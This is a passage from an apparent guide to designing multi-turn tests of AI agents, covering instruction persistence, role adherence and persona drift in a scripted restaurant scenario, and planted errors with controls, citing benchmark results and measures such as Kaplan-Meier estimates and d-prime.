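*SEQUOR* tests whether an agent keeps following instructions more than whether it remembers facts. Canaverde and colleagues took 1,446 style and format instructions, such as a ban on pronouns, from real conversations. They wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users and ran each set under seven schedules, which gives 1,400 conversations. The schedules differ in when the user introduces, adds or replaces instructions. A reply counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in force at that turn.

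The table compares the first turn with the fiftieth. The best model overall was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| When the user gives instructions | Average fall in accuracy, 11 models | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then two more at intervals | 63% | 40% |
| Additions and replacements at random | 27% | 9% |

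Part of the fall behind the 63% figure comes from a harder task, since those conversations begin with one instruction and end with three. But even after the third instruction was given, accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with three, so spreading the instructions out evidently made them harder to follow together.

Some models ran out of context window and lost the beginning of the conversation, which may explain part of the decline with instructions given at the start. It can't explain the decline in the random schedule, where the user had given every instruction in force within the previous 15 turns.

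Replacing an instruction, by contrast, brought accuracy back to about its original level each time, but accuracy then fell faster than before. An agent that passes a check right after a change may therefore fail the same check five turns later, and a builder who tests only once will miss the later failure.

The judge looked only at the instructions still in force, so a reply that followed both the new instruction and the one it replaced could pass. To test whether an agent has dropped the old instruction, the builder should choose a new one that conflicts with it, for example by asking for all capitals and later for all lower case.

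In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) built this kind of conflict into a benchmark called EvolIF. They sorted instructions into 12 groups. Instructions in the same group exclude one another, so at most one from each group can apply at a time. At each turn, a program selects whether to continue the current topic, start a new one or return to an old one. It also adds, removes or changes instructions. A language model then writes these choices as a natural message.

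Returning to an earlier topic tests whether the agent remembers which instructions belong to which task. Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech in exactly four paragraphs, then asks for a short product description, then says, "Back to the speech. Make it funnier." The speech should still have four paragraphs, but an agent that keeps a single running list of rules will follow the most recent length instruction and shorten it.

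An EvolIF conversation continues until the model has failed three turns in a row, so stronger models get longer and harder conversations. Across 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every instruction in 14.1 of them, though its longest unbroken run averaged 8.8. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 11.4 fully correct turns, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.9. The steepest drops came around the fourth and eleventh turns.

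After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time. This figure understates how often models recover, because the stopping rule ends every conversation after three failures in a row, which guarantees at least two failed attempts to recover.

### Which checks models still fail

The best-known low score in this area is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41.4% on *MultiChallenge*, the highest of six leading models in January 2025. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of those six models had failed, so the score reflects performance on selected hard cases. The differences between types of check are more informative. Claude followed an instruction from the first turn in 59% of cases, used an earlier fact without a reminder in 37%, and handled a return to an earlier draft in 24%.

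The 273 conversations were short, averaging about five turns, and longer ones were no harder. The difficulty apparently came from working out which part of the conversation mattered, so a builder can write a demanding check without a very long script.

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provides scores for nine newer models on seven other benchmarks. All nine scored between 85% and 94% on MT-Bench-101, a set of short general conversations that no longer separates them well. On Multi-IF, which adds instructions over three turns, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75%. The best score on MemoryCode, where coding instructions arrive over a long series of sessions, was 45%.

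These scores are strict because each conversation gets the score of its worst turn. Most benchmarks limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34% on Multi-IF, which probably understates its ability to follow instructions. MemoryCode allowed four times as many tokens, so the limit is less likely to explain the low scores there.

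Taken together, the results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models have the most trouble with these checks:

- following several instructions that arrived at different times;
- using an earlier fact when nothing in the latest message points to it;
- leaving a stored fact out of an answer where it doesn't belong.

Recalling one clearly stated fact or following an instruction that has just changed is much easier. Checks for these abilities are still worth including, because an agent that fails them is unlikely to pass the harder checks for the right reason. The evidence on instructions that an agent must carry out at a certain reply is older. GoodAI's agents often miscounted replies in 2024, but newer models may count better, which a builder can test with a few short runs.

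## Writing checks for role adherence

An agent can remember the whole meal and still answer the waiter as a chatbot would, so role adherence needs checks of its own. "Stays in role" is too vague to score, because two people could read the same transcript and disagree. A builder can make it precise by listing what the agent must do or avoid in every reply. For the restaurant customer, the list could look like this:

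| Requirement | A reply that passes | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks as the assigned character | "I'll have the trout, please." | "What can I get you this evening?" |
| Does not speak for the counterpart | Asks for the bill and stops | Asks for the bill, then writes the waiter's answer |
| Does not announce that it is an AI | "No dessert for me, I'm full." | "As an AI, I can't eat dessert." |
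| Keeps to the character's knowledge and powers | "Is there cream in the soup?" | "The chef has just added cream to the soup." |
| Keeps the required manner | One or two spoken sentences | A bulleted comparison of the desserts |

A text search can find many failures of the second and third kinds, for example by looking for the label "Waiter:" or the words "language model" in the agent's reply. The other requirements need a judge that reads the reply in context.

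Reversed roles are especially easy to miss. Luo and Laban (2026) describe *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between two models. In one example, a model plays a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning. Two messages later, the client asks the other speaker, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" and later still offers emotional support. Luo and Laban call it echoing when one speaker takes over the other's role. The client never mentions being an AI and every sentence is fluent, so a text search would find nothing wrong.

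For the fourth requirement, the builder should write down what the character knows and can do. A customer knows the menu, their own tastes and whatever the waiter has said. They can order, ask, complain or leave, but they can't see into the kitchen or decide that the food has arrived. The model can harmlessly invent a favourite wine, as an actor would, but not a dish of the day, because that changes the restaurant. The builder can test this limit by having the waiter ask, "Do you know if the chef has started your pie?", to which the customer should say no.

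Some characters have to know less than the model does. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale evidence that models told to play struggling students still do well on the students' tasks. A test that gives the agent such a role should include a question the character ought to get wrong.

The checks also need to specify when the role applies. In the LTM Benchmark, the agent should speak as a customer only when a message begins with "Waiter:", so an agent that orders soup in reply to a shopping-list message also fails. One unlabeled message in the middle of the meal is enough to test this.

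### Which recorded failures count

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report that the restaurant test gave the most variable results in the benchmark. They mention two problems with role adherence: Claude added stage directions, and the Mixtral models often wrote both sides of the conversation. In the run described earlier, Claude 3 Opus also told the waiter that it was an AI and could not eat.

If the agent writes the waiter's lines, it has clearly failed. This breaks the second requirement and makes the rest of the run impossible to interpret, because the agent's version of the meal no longer matches the program's. A bug in the code that marks the end of each message and stops the model there can produce the same symptom, so the builder should check that code before blaming the model.

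An agent that tells the waiter it is an AI also fails, but the reason is less clear. The memory span in that run was 120,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus had a context window of 200,000, so the opening instruction should still have been available. The model may have failed to use it, or the question about food may have triggered a trained habit. To find out which, the builder can rerun the test with the instruction repeated just before the waiter's line. If the agent then orders normally, it probably failed to use the earlier instruction.

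Stage directions are a failure only if the instruction clearly rules them out, and the restaurant test's instruction doesn't. An agent playing the customer is still in role when it describes smiling at the waiter, and the detail arguably makes the customer more convincing. But if the agent writes that the waiter hurries off and returns with the right dish, it has played the waiter's part too, whatever punctuation it uses.

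An agent can also adopt a role only partly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used three labels: fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing and not role-playing. "Somewhat role-playing" covers a model that still identifies as an AI but shows some features of the role. They found this common with roles close to a chatbot's usual work, such as a lawyer, where a model might say it was a language model and then offer legal advice. An agent playing a restaurant customer would get the same label if it said, "As an AI I can't taste it, but I'll order the pie." The program can continue with the order, and the builder can record the role failure separately.

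### Scoring each turn or timing the first departure

The simplest measure is a pass or fail for each turn. Another is the turn at which the agent first leaves its role. These measures can rank agents differently.

Suppose two agents each have a ten-turn conversation. The first writes one of the waiter's lines in turn 3 but stays in role for the other nine turns. The second stays in role for seven turns, then spends the last three advising the waiter on the menu. The first agent passes more turns, but the second lasts longer before its first failure. If one lapse would ruin the conversation, as in the restaurant script, the timing of the first failure matters more. If the conversation could carry on, the share of turns in role is more informative, and the second agent's failure to recover is more worrying.

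A builder who records a result for every turn can calculate both measures later, but the test has to continue after a role failure. This is easier with a static script than with one that depends on each order.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, studied one-minute spoken conversations in which two models played roles such as doctor and patient. They recorded when each model first entered its role and when it first left it. Small talk at the start didn't count as entering. A judge also labelled each model's adherence over the whole conversation as yes, partly or no.

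Recording entry time was essential because departure time alone would have made PersonaPlex, one of the three main models, look the most reliable. In more than half of its runs with a copy of itself, it never entered its role, but once it did, it rarely left. Raon-SpeechChat usually entered its role within about ten seconds, but it later drifted out of it in more than half of the runs with its own copy. It still had the highest adherence score in those conversations, 0.72, because Kim and colleagues counted "partly" as being in role.

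Many runs end before the agent has left its role, and the builder can't treat those as departures or discard them. Kim and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The calculation at each point includes only the runs that are still going.

Suppose a builder runs the restaurant test ten times. In turn 3, two agents leave the role. After turn 4, three more runs end because the agent ordered something that wasn't on the menu. Five runs remain, and in turn 6 one of those agents leaves the role. The estimated chance of staying in role through turn 6 is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. Counting three departures in ten runs would give 70%, but that treats the three runs that ended early as if their agents had stayed in role through turn 6. The 64% estimate assumes that those three agents would have done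 about as well as the others. If agents that forget the menu are also more likely to leave the role, even 64% is too high.

Kim and colleagues also tested role adherence when the other speaker keeps changing the subject. In one scenario, a cook is trying to rescue a split sauce while a neighbour talks about an escaped dog. PersonaPlex's average adherence was 0.29 with such a partner, compared with 0.51 when both speakers had engaging roles. MiniCPM-o's score barely changed (0.59 compared with 0.62), while Raon's was higher with the distracting partner (0.83 compared with 0.68).

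A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better conversation. A model can keep its role by ignoring the other speaker, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model playing a restaurant customer stays in role if it keeps ordering pie after the waiter reports a kitchen fire. Kim and colleagues left text models out of this scenario because those models passed easily by producing their own lines without responding to the partner. The builder should check separately whether the reply makes sense as a response to the last message.

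### Repeating a probe question

Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned role or character as a conversation gets longer. Each step may be too small for a pass/fail check to detect. One way to measure the drift is to ask the agent the same question at intervals and compare its answers.

Luo and Laban used three fixed questions, about the character's values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation. They asked them before the conversation and again at set turns. Each time, they used a separate call to the model that contained the character description and the conversation so far. The answers never entered the main conversation, so the measurement could not remind the agent of its role. A computer program called an embedding model, written here as E, then turned each answer into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar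 directions. The measure is:

drift = 1 − cos(E(answer at start), E(answer at turn t))

Drift is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. Drift is 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

An invented example can use embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands. The builder asks the restaurant customer, "Who are you, and why are you here?"

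| When | Answer | Embedding | Cosine with the first answer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "I'm a customer, here for dinner." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Turn 5 | "I'm having dinner and waiting for my pie." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Turn 12 | "I'm here to help you choose a dish." | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each list here has a length of 1, so multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine. With other lengths, the builder would also divide by the product of the two lengths.

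The distance shows only that the answer has changed. An agent that says "I'm an AI language model" at the start and again at turn 12 has a drift score of zero, even though it was never in role. A customer who was hungry at the start and has since eaten should give a different answer, but this correct change also raises the score. The method also assumes that embeddings reflect meaning regardless of wording, which isn't always true. "I can eat dairy" and "I can't eat dairy" share almost all their words and may have similar embeddings.

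The choice of question also matters. Luo and Laban tried labelling every line of the conversation shown to each model as either its own or its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, human readers found echoing in 82% of a sample of ordinary conversations, but in none of those with the new labels. The drift scores for the same pairing fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Questions about values and motivation were evidently a poor way to detect whether the client had started giving advice.

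An agent may describe its role correctly and still not act it out. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work from their group in which models gave stable answers about their character when asked directly, while the character's behaviour faded from the conversation. A probe therefore works best alongside checks on the agent's ordinary replies. The builder should also ask the probe question several times at the start, because the differences between those answers show how much variation to expect without drift.

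### How far agents drift

In an early study from 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Newer models still drift in some settings, but the results depend heavily on what researchers measure.

Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD. Each student told a friend about their day at school in a conversation of 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judges who hadn't seen the character description rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In the conversations without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

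Some of this large decline may be due to the conversation moving on to subjects that give a student less opportunity to show symptoms. The change of subject can't be the only cause, because reminders kept the scores higher in the same kind of conversation.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied a different kind of role, the cautious manner that companies train into their assistants. They took a real programming session with 1,242 user turns and copied the conversation at 12 points. In each copy, they told the model to set the coding aside, asked an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy. A model might say in a fresh chat that it had no preferences, but name Python as its favourite language after the coding session.

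The baseline for each answer was one given after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure as the real session. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. On the five questions closest to coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the average difference ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

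In an extension to 57 sessions, the average difference for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and judges from different companies disagreed even about its direction. Comparisons between models were more robust. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points while GPT-6 hardly changed, so some newer models still drift.

These figures don't predict how well an agent will play a restaurant customer. A customer is supposed to have preferences, so an agent that disclaims them in that role is closer to failing. Most of the models were continuing a conversation that Claude had written, so Ding and colleagues did not measure how they drift over their own sessions. A test builder can still copy the filler control. If an agent loses its role after a real conversation but keeps it after filler of the same length, length alone isn't the cause.

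In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argued that drift may level off. They compared the word predictions of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 during short conversations. In one task, the models had to write in a formal style while the user kept asking for something more conversational. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. The difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing.

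The finding is useful evidence against the idea that every conversation must get steadily worse, but the support for a stable level is weaker. The formal-writing task lasted only eight turns. Large differences tended to shrink on the next turn, which Dongre and colleagues also took as a sign of a stabilising force, but random variation produces the same pattern because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. A stable level can also be a bad one, as when an agent playing a customer gives the waiter menu advice in every turn.

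The results of Leins and colleagues don't directly contradict this, because they measured visible behaviour over a longer conversation. Their results also suggest that a task can contain repeated reminders of the agent's goal. In the restaurant test, every line from the waiter is labelled, and in most of them the waiter asks a question only a customer could answer. An open conversation with a friend gives far fewer cues, so a builder who wants to test for drift should include some stretches of small talk.

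### What reminders do

Leins and colleagues compared several ways of reminding the model of its character. Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, a reminder came only when the symptom score had moved too far from its first value. Each reminder was in the model's input for only one reply.

| Reminder | When it came | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
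|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | – | 7.6 |
| Two general sentences | Fixed points | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two general sentences | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full character description | Fixed points | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full character description | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Instructions about the behaviour that had changed | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule. It didn't save reminders either, since those conversations typically had three to five. The content of the reminders made more difference, but the 87% figure calls for some caution. The model that wrote those instructions received the ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, and the same ratings produced the final score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steering the student towards the questionnaire rather than from playing the character better.

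The effect of the fixed reminders also wore off quickly. With the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a reminder came in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 when none did. A builder who rates the agent only right after reminders will overestimate its stability.

As with a system instruction, a score obtained with reminders applies only to an agent that has them. Ding and colleagues found that a short message restating the assistant's identity brought most models' answers back to their usual manner. On a separate set of formatting tasks, however, it worked no better than a similar message that didn't mention identity. Part of the benefit may come from the interruption itself, so a builder who wants to know whether a role reminder helps should compare it with an unrelated message of the same length.

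### Why agents leave their roles

Li and colleagues suggested that the opening instruction loses influence as the conversation grows because the model has more other text to attend to. The benefit of reminders fits this explanation. Ding and colleagues' finding that drift was already present at their first measurement and didn't grow afterwards fits it less well. But the manner they studied comes from training, not from an opening instruction, so their result doesn't rule out the explanation for assigned characters.

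Training may pull an agent out of character. Luo and Laban propose that a model playing a client starts to give advice because it was trained to be helpful. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence from inside three open models. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models played 275 characters, then compared the average with the activity of the ordinary assistant. They call the direction of the difference the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activity slightly away from the assistant made it more likely to take on a character fully, and pushing it further often produced mystical or theatrical speech.

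Lu and colleagues changed the activity and saw the behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that a model's attachment to the assistant role affects how well it plays another one, but not that this attachment causes drift in a restaurant conversation. The drift they observed went the opposite way, away from the assistant, and occurred mainly when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own workings. They also found that coding kept models close to the assistant, while Ding and colleagues found a change of manner after coding sessions. Different models can't fully explain this discrepancy, because Ding and colleagues also found the change in Qwen 3 32B, which both groups tested. But Ding and colleagues asked their questions after telling the model to leave the coding task, so the results may still be compatible.

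The best-supported cause of reversed roles is the way the software labels the speakers. Chat models learn to treat some messages as the user's and others as their own. If the labels in a shared transcript don't match the speaker's point of view, the model may continue the wrong part. Luo and Laban changed the labels while keeping the characters and models the same, and the echoing disappeared in all nine pairings they tested. A builder should rule this out first, since it is a fault in the test and is easy to fix.

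Luo and Laban also suggest that small slips can compound when two models talk, because each imitates the other's mistakes. The restaurant's waiter is a program, so it can't pick up the customer's habits, but a counterpart played by a model may drift too. An agent can also copy its own earlier replies, including reluctant ones, as Castillo-Bolado and colleagues noticed. After an agent playing the customer tells the waiter that it can't eat, its next refusal may have more to do with that reply than with the role. The first departure from the role is therefore the best place to look for a cause. The builder can test whether it led to the later ones by replacing that reply with a correct one and continuing the conversation from there.

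## Planting an error and seeing whether the agent notices

An agent playing a restaurant customer can stay in character and still accept the wrong dish without objecting. To test for this, the builder scripts a deliberate mistake for the other character. The result is informative only if the agent could have spotted the mistake from the conversation and had a reason to mention it.

### Making the error detectable

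In a written test, the agent knows only what the waiter says. If the waiter puts down a plate and says only "Here you are, enjoy your meal", the agent can't tell that the plate holds lamb stew instead of mushroom pie. The waiter has to name the dish, as the restaurant program does.

The error should also contradict an earlier turn, because something that is only odd may have an innocent explanation. A waiter who brings bread that nobody ordered may just be generous, and one who says "The chef recommends the lamb stew tonight" may be offering a replacement. Test designers can check the error by showing a few people the transcript up to and including it and asking whether anything is wrong. If they disagree, the line needs rewriting.

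A real customer might ignore a missing slice of lemon, so the error has to be worth mentioning. The builder can make it more serious by telling the agent at the start that its character doesn't eat meat. The agent then has a strong reason to reject the lamb stew, but it can do so without remembering that it ordered the pie. This version is therefore a useful test of whether the agent speaks up, but a poor one of whether it remembers its order.

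The waiter's wording also matters, because "Is that what you ordered?" prompts the agent to check, whereas "Enjoy your meal" invites a thank-you. A test can use either line, but results from the two aren't comparable.

Finally, as with other memory checks, the builder can delete the relevant fact from the saved transcript. If the agent still objects to the stew when the transcript no longer mentions the pie, it has some other reason for objecting. It may have guessed that it is being tested.

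### Four outcomes

"The agent noticed" can mean several things, and a builder learns more by recording them separately.

| Outcome | Evidence | Example, after the waiter brings lamb stew |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The agent's written reasoning, or its answer when the waiter later asks if everything was right, mentions the mistake | It reasons that it ordered the pie, then says "Thank you" |
| Saying so | The reply points out the problem | "This isn't what I ordered." |
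| Correcting | The reply gives the right information | "I ordered the mushroom pie. Could you bring that?" |
| Carrying on | Later replies use the right information | Asks for a bill with one pie and no stew |

An agent can do some of these and not others. For example, it might say "This isn't what I ordered" but then ask for the trout, which it didn't order either. Or it might get the pie it ordered but later agree to pay for the stew.

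The agent might also say, "That's not my pie, but it looks lovely, so I'll keep it." A real customer could do the same, and the agent has clearly noticed the error and said so. If the next step in the script requires the correct pie, the waiter can insist on bringing it.

The restaurant test has only one checkpoint for all this. Its judge decides whether the customer noticed the mistake, and noticing counts even if the customer doesn't complain.

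### What happened at the wrong dish in 2024

In the restaurant test, a score below 0.6 means the run ended before the wrong dish arrived. A score of 0.6 means the dish arrived but the agent didn't notice the mistake, and a score of 0.8 or 1.0 means the agent noticed it.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran the test first on its own and then mixed with the benchmark's other tests. The table gives five agents' scores from three runs in each condition. MemGPT is an agent that decides when to search its stored notes.

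| Agent | Alone | Mixed, 2,000-token span | Mixed, 120,000-token span |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.0, 0.0 |
| MemGPT with GPT-4o-mini | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.0 |
| GoodAI's memory agent with Llama 3 70B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

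GPT-4 turbo caught the wrong dish in every run when the restaurant was its only task, and missed it in every one of these mixed runs. Three runs per condition would be weak evidence from one model, but GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern. GPT-4o also scored perfectly in all three runs of the restaurant task alone, and scored 0.6 in all three runs at 120,000 tokens.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues write that almost no agent noticed the mix-up at spans above 32,000 tokens, and that agents usually replied with an enthusiastic thank-you. According to the scores, several agents already missed it at 2,000 tokens. At that span, the whole meal fits easily into GPT-4 turbo's 128,000-token window, and the waiter has recently repeated the order. The model therefore probably still had the information, but it may have failed to use it.

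The exception they mention is GoodAI's memory agent with Llama 3 70B, which got full marks in 4 of 12 runs at spans of 32,000 tokens or more. The other eight runs ended with scores of 0.2 or 0.4, before the wrong dish arrived, so 4 in 12 is not the agent's rate of noticing errors. Including the runs at 2,000 tokens, it noticed the wrong dish all seven times it got that far. GPT-4o-mini reached the wrong dish in all 12 of its mixed runs, at spans from 2,000 to 200,000 tokens, and never noticed.

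A builder should therefore report both how many runs reached the planted error and how many agents caught it. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the runs that reach the error may be unusually good ones.

### Did the instruction discourage complaints?

The opening instruction tells the agent to avoid going off script, which an agent could reasonably interpret as accepting whatever the waiter brings. A score of 0.6 would then reflect obedience and be weak evidence of whether the agent was paying attention.

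The runs alone count against this explanation. GPT-4 turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus had the same instruction in these runs and noticed the wrong dish in all 12, so the instruction was not enough to stop them from complaining.

It could still have had an effect in combination with the other tests. The benchmark opens by asking the agent to answer extremely briefly and otherwise give "just short confirmations". In the mixed conversation, the agent gets used to replying this way to shopping lists and changes of name, and "Thank you" is also a short confirmation. Because agents tend to copy their own earlier replies, the agent might then interpret "avoid going off script" more strictly than it would in a fresh conversation.

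A builder could find out by comparing three versions of the instruction:

- Original: "Give straight answers and avoid going off script."
- Neutral: "Reply as the customer would."
- Permissive: "Reply as the customer would, including when you are unhappy with something."

Each version should run both alone and mixed with other tests. In each setting, the waiter should bring the wrong dish in half the runs and the right one in the other half, which gives 12 combinations in total. The menu, the other tests and the waiter's wording should stay the same throughout.

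| Result in the mixed runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With the neutral version, agents complain more about wrong dishes but no more about right ones | The original instruction discouraged justified complaints |
| With the permissive version, agents complain more about both | The instruction makes agents complain more without helping them tell right from wrong |
| All versions give similar results | Something else is responsible, such as the habit of short replies or a failure to use the order |

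The last result would call for another comparison, in which the builder removes the request for short confirmations from the start of the benchmark.

The program should also let the meal continue after a thank-you. A few turns later, the waiter can ask, "Did we get everything right today?" If the agent then mentions the stew, it probably noticed the error earlier and kept quiet, although the question may have made it check for the first time. If the agent says everything was fine, the waiter can ask what it ordered. Like the breakfast question in the hotel example, this separates forgetting from inattention.

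### Why some runs need no error

In the restaurant test, the first plate is always wrong, so an agent can pass by objecting to every plate. The right dish arrives one step later, but the program doesn't check how the agent reacts to it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) shows how much difference a control without errors can make. Agents worked through tasks such as booking travel or managing files by calling tools, which are programs that look up information or carry out actions. In most trials, Kraishan made one tool call go wrong. The tool sometimes returned an explicit error, such as a timeout message, and sometimes a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list missing one item. The remaining trials had no planted fault.

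The study covered six models, 24 tasks and 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded some of the trials because the fault never occurred. Another language model read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials had a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent reported a problem | 95% interval | Difference from no fault |
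|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% | 64.5 points |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% | 32.0 points |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% | – |

Agents reported a problem in more than half of the trials with wrong values, but they also did so in over a quarter of the trials where the tool had worked correctly (last row). Given these false alarms, agents may have made some of the reports about wrong values without noticing the error. Kraishan excluded from the last row any trial in which the tool returned a genuine error of its own. Agents correctly reported those errors 90% of the time.

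Agents reported 91.6% of timeouts, which are explicit errors, and 58.8% of wrong values. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since both occurred at the same median step of the task. The true detection rate for wrong values may be higher, because agents that noticed a wrong value and said nothing count as not noticing.

#### Measuring how well an agent tells the difference

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate can give very different agents the same score. For example, one agent might object to 65% of wrong dishes and 35% of right ones, while another objects to 31% of wrong dishes and only 1% of right ones. Both differences are 30 points. The second agent misses many errors, but its objections are nearly always correct.

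Researchers who study perception use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for this problem:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that the agent reports. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the agent is as likely to complain when nothing is wrong as when there is an error. For the two invented agents, d′ is 0.77 and 1.83.

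Applied to Kraishan's rates, the formula gives:

- explicit errors: z(91.3%) − z(26.8%) = 1.36 − (−0.62) = 1.98
- plausible wrong values: z(58.8%) − z(26.8%) = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84

These values are only illustrative. The formula assumes that the agent's evidence for a problem follows normal curves of equal width with and without an error, and the rates combine six models that behave differently. The formula also gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, which is common with few runs. A common fix is to add half a report to the count and one run to the total, so that 10 reports in 10 runs become 10.5 in 11, or about 95%.

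#### Adding the control to the restaurant test

In half the runs, chosen at random, the waiter should bring the right dish and say the same words as when bringing the wrong one. In these runs, an agent that says "Thank you" passes, and a complaint counts as a false alarm. Choosing at random is especially important if the agent eats several meals in one conversation, because it could otherwise learn to expect a mistake.

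Serving the correct dish is a useful control because it also tests the agent's memory. The kitchen didn't have the agent's first choice, so the agent had to order again, and an agent that remembers only the first choice will send back the correct plate. The test builder can also have the waiter shorten a long menu name to "your calamari". An agent that complains about the shortened name is comparing words too literally.

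### Errors that look like ordinary information

The wrong dish is more like Kraishan's wrong values than like the explicit errors. The waiter delivers it in the same friendly sentence as a correct dish, so the agent can notice the mistake only by comparing the dish with the order.

Asking the agent to be careful may not help much. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 an extra instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models reported 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan tested only one wording on one family of models, but the result is a reason not to assume that such an instruction will work.

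In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they miss a problem. They took professional and software tasks and altered one source of information in each, such as the user's request, a written procedure or a tool description. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false. Every altered task was still solvable, and the researchers compared it with the original.

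They then read the complete records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task and failed the altered one. In 27, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it into the final answer.

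Xu and colleagues read only failed runs, which leaves out any run in which the agent noticed the problem and solved the task, so their audit doesn't show that agents miss 90% of errors. They also chose a model that had done especially badly, and its average score on the professional tasks had fallen from 88 to 47. The audit is better evidence about how failures happen. A builder who sees only the wrong final answer can easily overlook that the agent said nothing about the problem several steps earlier.

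Another of their results fits Kraishan's finding. With the model Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is obvious, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. Each figure comes from only 19 altered tasks, and the two sets of tasks differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

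#### Invented memories

The counterpart can also make a false claim about what the agent said or knows. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 questions that assume a plausible but false shared memory. A language model scored each answer, with 100 for rejecting the false memory completely and 0 for going along with it.

GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four systems that stored past conversations. Part of the drop occurs because an assistant with no record of any conversation can safely say that it doesn't remember, while one with a memory system has to work out that the event in question is missing from its records.

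Better recall barely helped GPT-4o-mini spot false memories, so finding a stored fact is evidently different from recognising that a claim is unsupported. On a separate test of real memories, the model answered 78% of questions correctly with the memory system MEMOS and only 6% with Mem0. On the false memories, it scored 23 with MEMOS and 22 with Mem0.

In a roleplay, if the waiter says, "You had the trout last time you were here", the agent may play along, as an actor would, because a character can have a past that the script doesn't mention. The false claim should therefore be about the conversation itself, as in "You told me earlier that you don't eat mushrooms." The builder also needs a control in which the claim is true. Hu and colleagues used single questions, so their scores don't show how an agent would respond if the waiter insisted.

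### Carrying on after the error

An agent's ability to catch an error is only loosely connected to its ability to finish the scene. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before answering with ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models reported faults 9.3 points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to do something different after one. The two groups completed the tasks about equally often.

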